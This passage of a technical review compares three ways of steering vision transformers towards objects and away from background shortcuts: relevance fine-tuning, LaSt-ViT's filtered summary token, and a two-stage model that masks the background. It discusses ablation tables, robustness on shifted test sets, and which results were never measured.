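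### Did the redirected relevance cause the gain?

Fine-tuning can change a network in ways that have nothing to do with its relevance map. To separate the causes, Chefer and colleagues removed one term of the loss at a time:

| Fine-tuning | ViT-B, ImageNet | ViT-B, ImageNet-A | ViT-B, ObjectNet | DeiT-B, ImageNet-A | DeiT-B, ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 16.0% | 35.1% | 12.9% | 31.4% |
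| All three terms | 80.3% | 24.1% | 42.2% | 17.2% | 35.9% |
| No background term | 81.5% | 19.1% | 39.7% | 13.2% | 33.0% |
| No object term | 80.2% | 24.1% | 41.8% | 17.9% | 35.8% |
| No confidence term | 77.8% | 17.9% | 37.6% | 15.5% | 36.1% |
| True label instead of predicted label | 81.7% | 21.5% | 40.3% | 17.2% | 35.6% |

The background term matters much more than the object term. Without the background term, DeiT-B loses almost all of its gain on ImageNet-A and about two-thirds of its gain on ObjectNet. But ViT-B keeps 4.6 points of its 7.1-point gain on ObjectNet, so lowering the relevance of the background cannot fully explain that model's improvement.

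For ViT-B, the confidence term matters just as much. Without it, the gain on ImageNet-A falls from 8.1 points to 1.9. The term may only protect the classifier from damage while the relevance terms produce the gain, or it may help on its own. The published ablations don't include a run with the confidence term alone, which would distinguish these explanations. They also don't include a run with masks from the wrong images, which would show whether the masks have to mark the object.

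Results from an older method, Right for the Right Reasons, suggest that part of the gain has a different source. This method penalises the network's sensitivity to background pixels and trains on the true labels. Chefer and colleagues had difficulty getting its background loss to converge, yet the method still raised ViT-B to 18.9% on ImageNet-A and 38.1% on ObjectNet. Some of that improvement may come from additional training on a few images.

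They also replaced the relevance map with the raw attention weights of the last layer, which earlier studies had found to be a poor guide to what a network uses. ViT-B still reached 21.7% on ImageNet-A and 40.0% on ObjectNet, keeping about 70% of the full gains. Either raw attention is a better guide than those studies suggest, or much of the gain doesn't require an accurate map.

The gain in robustness carries over to classes that were not in the fine-tuning set. On ImageNet-A, ViT-B's accuracy rose by 8.1 points both on the 500 classes used for fine-tuning and on the others, so the model did not simply memorise what certain objects look like. On ordinary ImageNet images, however, accuracy stayed at 82.0% for the fine-tuned classes and fell from 81.0% to 78.6% for the other half. The overall loss of 1.2 points therefore came entirely from the classes left out of fine-tuning.

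Some of the new errors are debatable. The largest drop on ImageNet-A was 30 points, for the class "pool table". In the first three photographs of this class that the network used to classify correctly and now gets wrong, other objects stand in the foreground, and the network predicts "bucket" (for a hat), "Egyptian cat" and "running shoe". The last two predictions correctly name something in the picture. A network that concentrates on the main object will do worse when the official label refers to something behind that object.

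### Parts instead of whole objects

A mask of the whole object is a crude target, because a beak is more useful for identifying a bird than a patch of its back. In *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning*, Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein (2026) used a language model to list visible features for each class, such as "long beak", and a segmentation program to find them in the training images. Their loss raises relevance on these features and lowers it everywhere else. In their comparison, ViT-B reached 26.1% on ImageNet-A, compared with 24.1% with whole-object masks, and its ImageNet accuracy was also higher (82.6% against 80.3%).

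These results need independent replication. When Elisha and colleagues removed their classification term, ViT-B's accuracies on six of nine test sets came within a tenth of a point of those Chefer and colleagues had reported for the same ablation. Such close agreement is surprising because the two studies used different masks, relevance maps and loss terms, so Elisha and colleagues' study is not good evidence that the earlier findings replicate.

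They also allow features outside the object, and give water as possible evidence for a duck. Water is the cue that fails in the Waterbirds test, so a network trained this way could have a sensible-looking relevance map and still depend on a shortcut.

### Building the summary from stable patches

Shi and colleagues observed that the patches most similar to a ViT's summary of an image often lie in the background. Their remedy, LaSt-ViT, needs no masks and changes how the network builds the summary during pretraining. The final vector of each patch is a list of numbers, called channels. LaSt-ViT treats the list as a signal and uses a Fourier transform to separate slow changes along it from fast ones. It then weakens the fast changes, a step known as low-pass filtering, and converts the result back into a list. Patch $i$ gets a separate score for each channel $j$:

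$$S_{ij} = \frac{\hat{x}_{ij}}{|\hat{x}_{ij} - x_{ij}| + \varepsilon}$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is the original value, $\hat{x}_{ij}$ is the smoothed one, and $\varepsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. For each channel, LaSt-ViT averages the original values of the $K$ patches with the highest scores. These averages form the new CLS vector, and different channels can use different patches.

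Shi and colleagues argue that patches on an object have a more uniform meaning than background patches, so their values change less from channel to channel. This doesn't fully justify the score, which is also higher for large positive values, not just stable ones. If smoothing changes one value from 2.1 to 2.0 and another from 0.3 to 0.2, the first scores about 20 and the second about 2, although both changed by 0.1. The order of a ViT's channels also has no built-in meaning, so it isn't obvious why neighbouring channels should have similar values. However, the network trains with the filter in place and may learn features that suit it.

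The method moves the summary towards the object. The share of images where the patch most similar to the summary lies inside the object's box rose from 42.7% to 55.1% for a supervised ViT, from 44.5% to 69.7% for DINO, and from 39.8% to 50.1% for CLIP. The method also improved results on tasks that depend on locating things. When a CLIP ViT-B/16 outlined objects in a standard collection of photographs, the average overlap with the correct outlines rose from 49% to 75%.

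ImageNet accuracy did not visibly drop. A supervised ViT with 49 patches reached 64.8% when each channel used its seven best patches, compared with 64.3% for ordinary averaging. The difference is too small to count as a gain and may be chance, because a version using all 49 patches, which amounts to ordinary averaging, reached 64.9%.

Shi and colleagues report no accuracy on ImageNet-A, ObjectNet or images with swapped backgrounds, so their results do not show whether LaSt-ViT makes a classifier more robust. Better localisation would not guarantee robustness, because LaSt-ViT selects tokens after the last layer, when a token on a husky may already contain information about the snow around it.

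### A classifier that receives only part of the image

Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2025), in *Inherently Faithful Attention Maps for Vision Transformers*, close this route by hiding the background before the classifier processes it. Their model consists of two ViTs. The first receives the whole image and divides its patches among a chosen number of object parts and a background. It learns to do this from image labels and from general assumptions about the shape of parts, without any masks from people. The second ViT classifies the image from the object parts alone. In each of its layers, attention becomes

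$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{D}} + M\right)V$$

where the usual scores are in $QK^\top/\sqrt{D}$, and $M_{ij}$ is $-\infty$ if patch $i$ or patch $j$ is hidden and 0 otherwise. After the softmax, a score of $-\infty$ becomes a weight of exactly zero, so the effect is the same as token dropping. A yes-or-no mask normally blocks gradient descent, so the backward pass uses a soft version of it. This lets the second network's errors improve the first network's selection. During training, the model also hides 30% of the discovered parts at random, which prevents it from depending on a single one.

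The table compares this model with an ordinary classifier that starts from the same DINOv2 network:

| Test | Ordinary classifier | Two-stage model |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, worst group | 95.8% | 97.0% |
| Cats and dogs (MetaShift), worst group | 76.8% | 88.6% |
| 200 bird species, original backgrounds | 91.6% | 90.4% |
| The same species, new backgrounds | 68.4% | 86.2% |

In MetaShift, most dogs in the training images are outdoors and most cats are indoors, but all the test images show indoor scenes. The bird species test gives the clearest result because its two test sets contain the same birds. The ordinary classifier's score dropped 23 points on new backgrounds, while the two-stage model's dropped 4. On ImageNet-9, the gap between scores on same-class and random-class backgrounds was 6.0 points for the ordinary DINOv2 classifier and 2.4 for the two-stage model.

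Hiding the background early accounts for most of the improvement. When Aniraj and colleagues used only the first network, which applies its mask just to the final tokens, accuracy on the species with new backgrounds fell from 86.1% to 76.0% with four parts. They had fine-tuned the second network completely and the first only in part, so the extra training could have explained the difference, but accuracy was still 83.7% with the second network frozen. Using a soft mask instead of a yes-or-no mask gave 85.7%, so where the model applies the mask matters much more than whether the mask is strict.

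This restriction is a safeguard, unlike a small sufficient set, because the design determines which patches the second network cannot use. Someone checking the model can inspect the selected regions and remove one that shouldn't be there. With eight parts on MetaShift, for instance, one part regularly covered indoor furnishings, which tend to appear with cats. Removing that part raised worst-group accuracy from 78.8% to 81.7%, and also removing patches that fitted their assigned part poorly raised it to 83.0%. But with four parts, the model reached 88.6% without any correction, so the number of parts matters.

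The safeguard is incomplete because the first network still receives the whole image, so the background can influence which patches it selects. The shape of the selection could then pass information about the background to the second network, just as masks revealed labels in the retraining experiments. Aniraj and colleagues acknowledge this risk for earlier models of this kind. Their assumptions about part shapes probably reduce the risk, and without those assumptions accuracy on the species with new backgrounds dropped to 80.2%.

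The other limit is that a selected region can contain a shortcut. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so the tube often reveals the diagnosis in chest X-rays. Aniraj and colleagues tested their model on images without this cue, measuring how often it scored a diseased lung higher than a healthy one, where 50% is chance. The model reached 66%, or 69% after similar corrections, compared with 92% on the full test set. The best ordinary network with the same pretraining reached 54%. Removing the part that covered the centre of the chest helped most, and tubes often appear there while collapsed lungs rarely do.

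### What each method needs, and what nobody measured

| Method | Extra information | Training | What it restricts | Tested on shifted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance fine-tuning | Object masks for 1,500 images, human or automatic | Short fine-tuning of a finished ViT | The relevance map | Yes |
| LaSt-ViT | None | New pretraining | The final tokens that form the summary | No |
| Two-stage model | A suitable number of parts | Joint training of two ViTs | The patches the classifier receives | Yes |

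Relevance fine-tuning takes the least computation for someone who already has a trained network. It needs only one graphics card, and the network runs at its usual speed afterwards. Training the two-stage model on ImageNet took 34 hours on eight large graphics cards. Aniraj and colleagues estimate that this model needs about 30% more computation per image than a single ViT, assuming the object covers 30% of the picture.

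None of these studies measured the size of minimal sufficient sets before and after the change. Carter and colleagues did so for ensembling and input dropout, but neither method directs a network towards the object. In the two-stage model, the selected region is sufficient for the second network by design, since that network receives nothing else. But the region need not be minimal, and a single part of it might often be enough.

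The closest measurement comes from Chefer and colleagues, who hid between 10% and 90% of the pixels in 5,000 images and averaged the accuracy. When they hid the least relevant pixels first, leaving the most relevant ones visible longest, ViT-B averaged 51.4% before fine-tuning and 53.5% afterwards, while DeiT-B went from 60.3% to 59.4%. The most relevant pixels were therefore about as useful on their own as before, but these averages don't show how few of them would have been enough. Fine-tuning could have changed that number in either direction. A network that spreads its relevance over a whole dog may need to see more of the dog, or it may have learned to recognise the dog from any of several small pieces.
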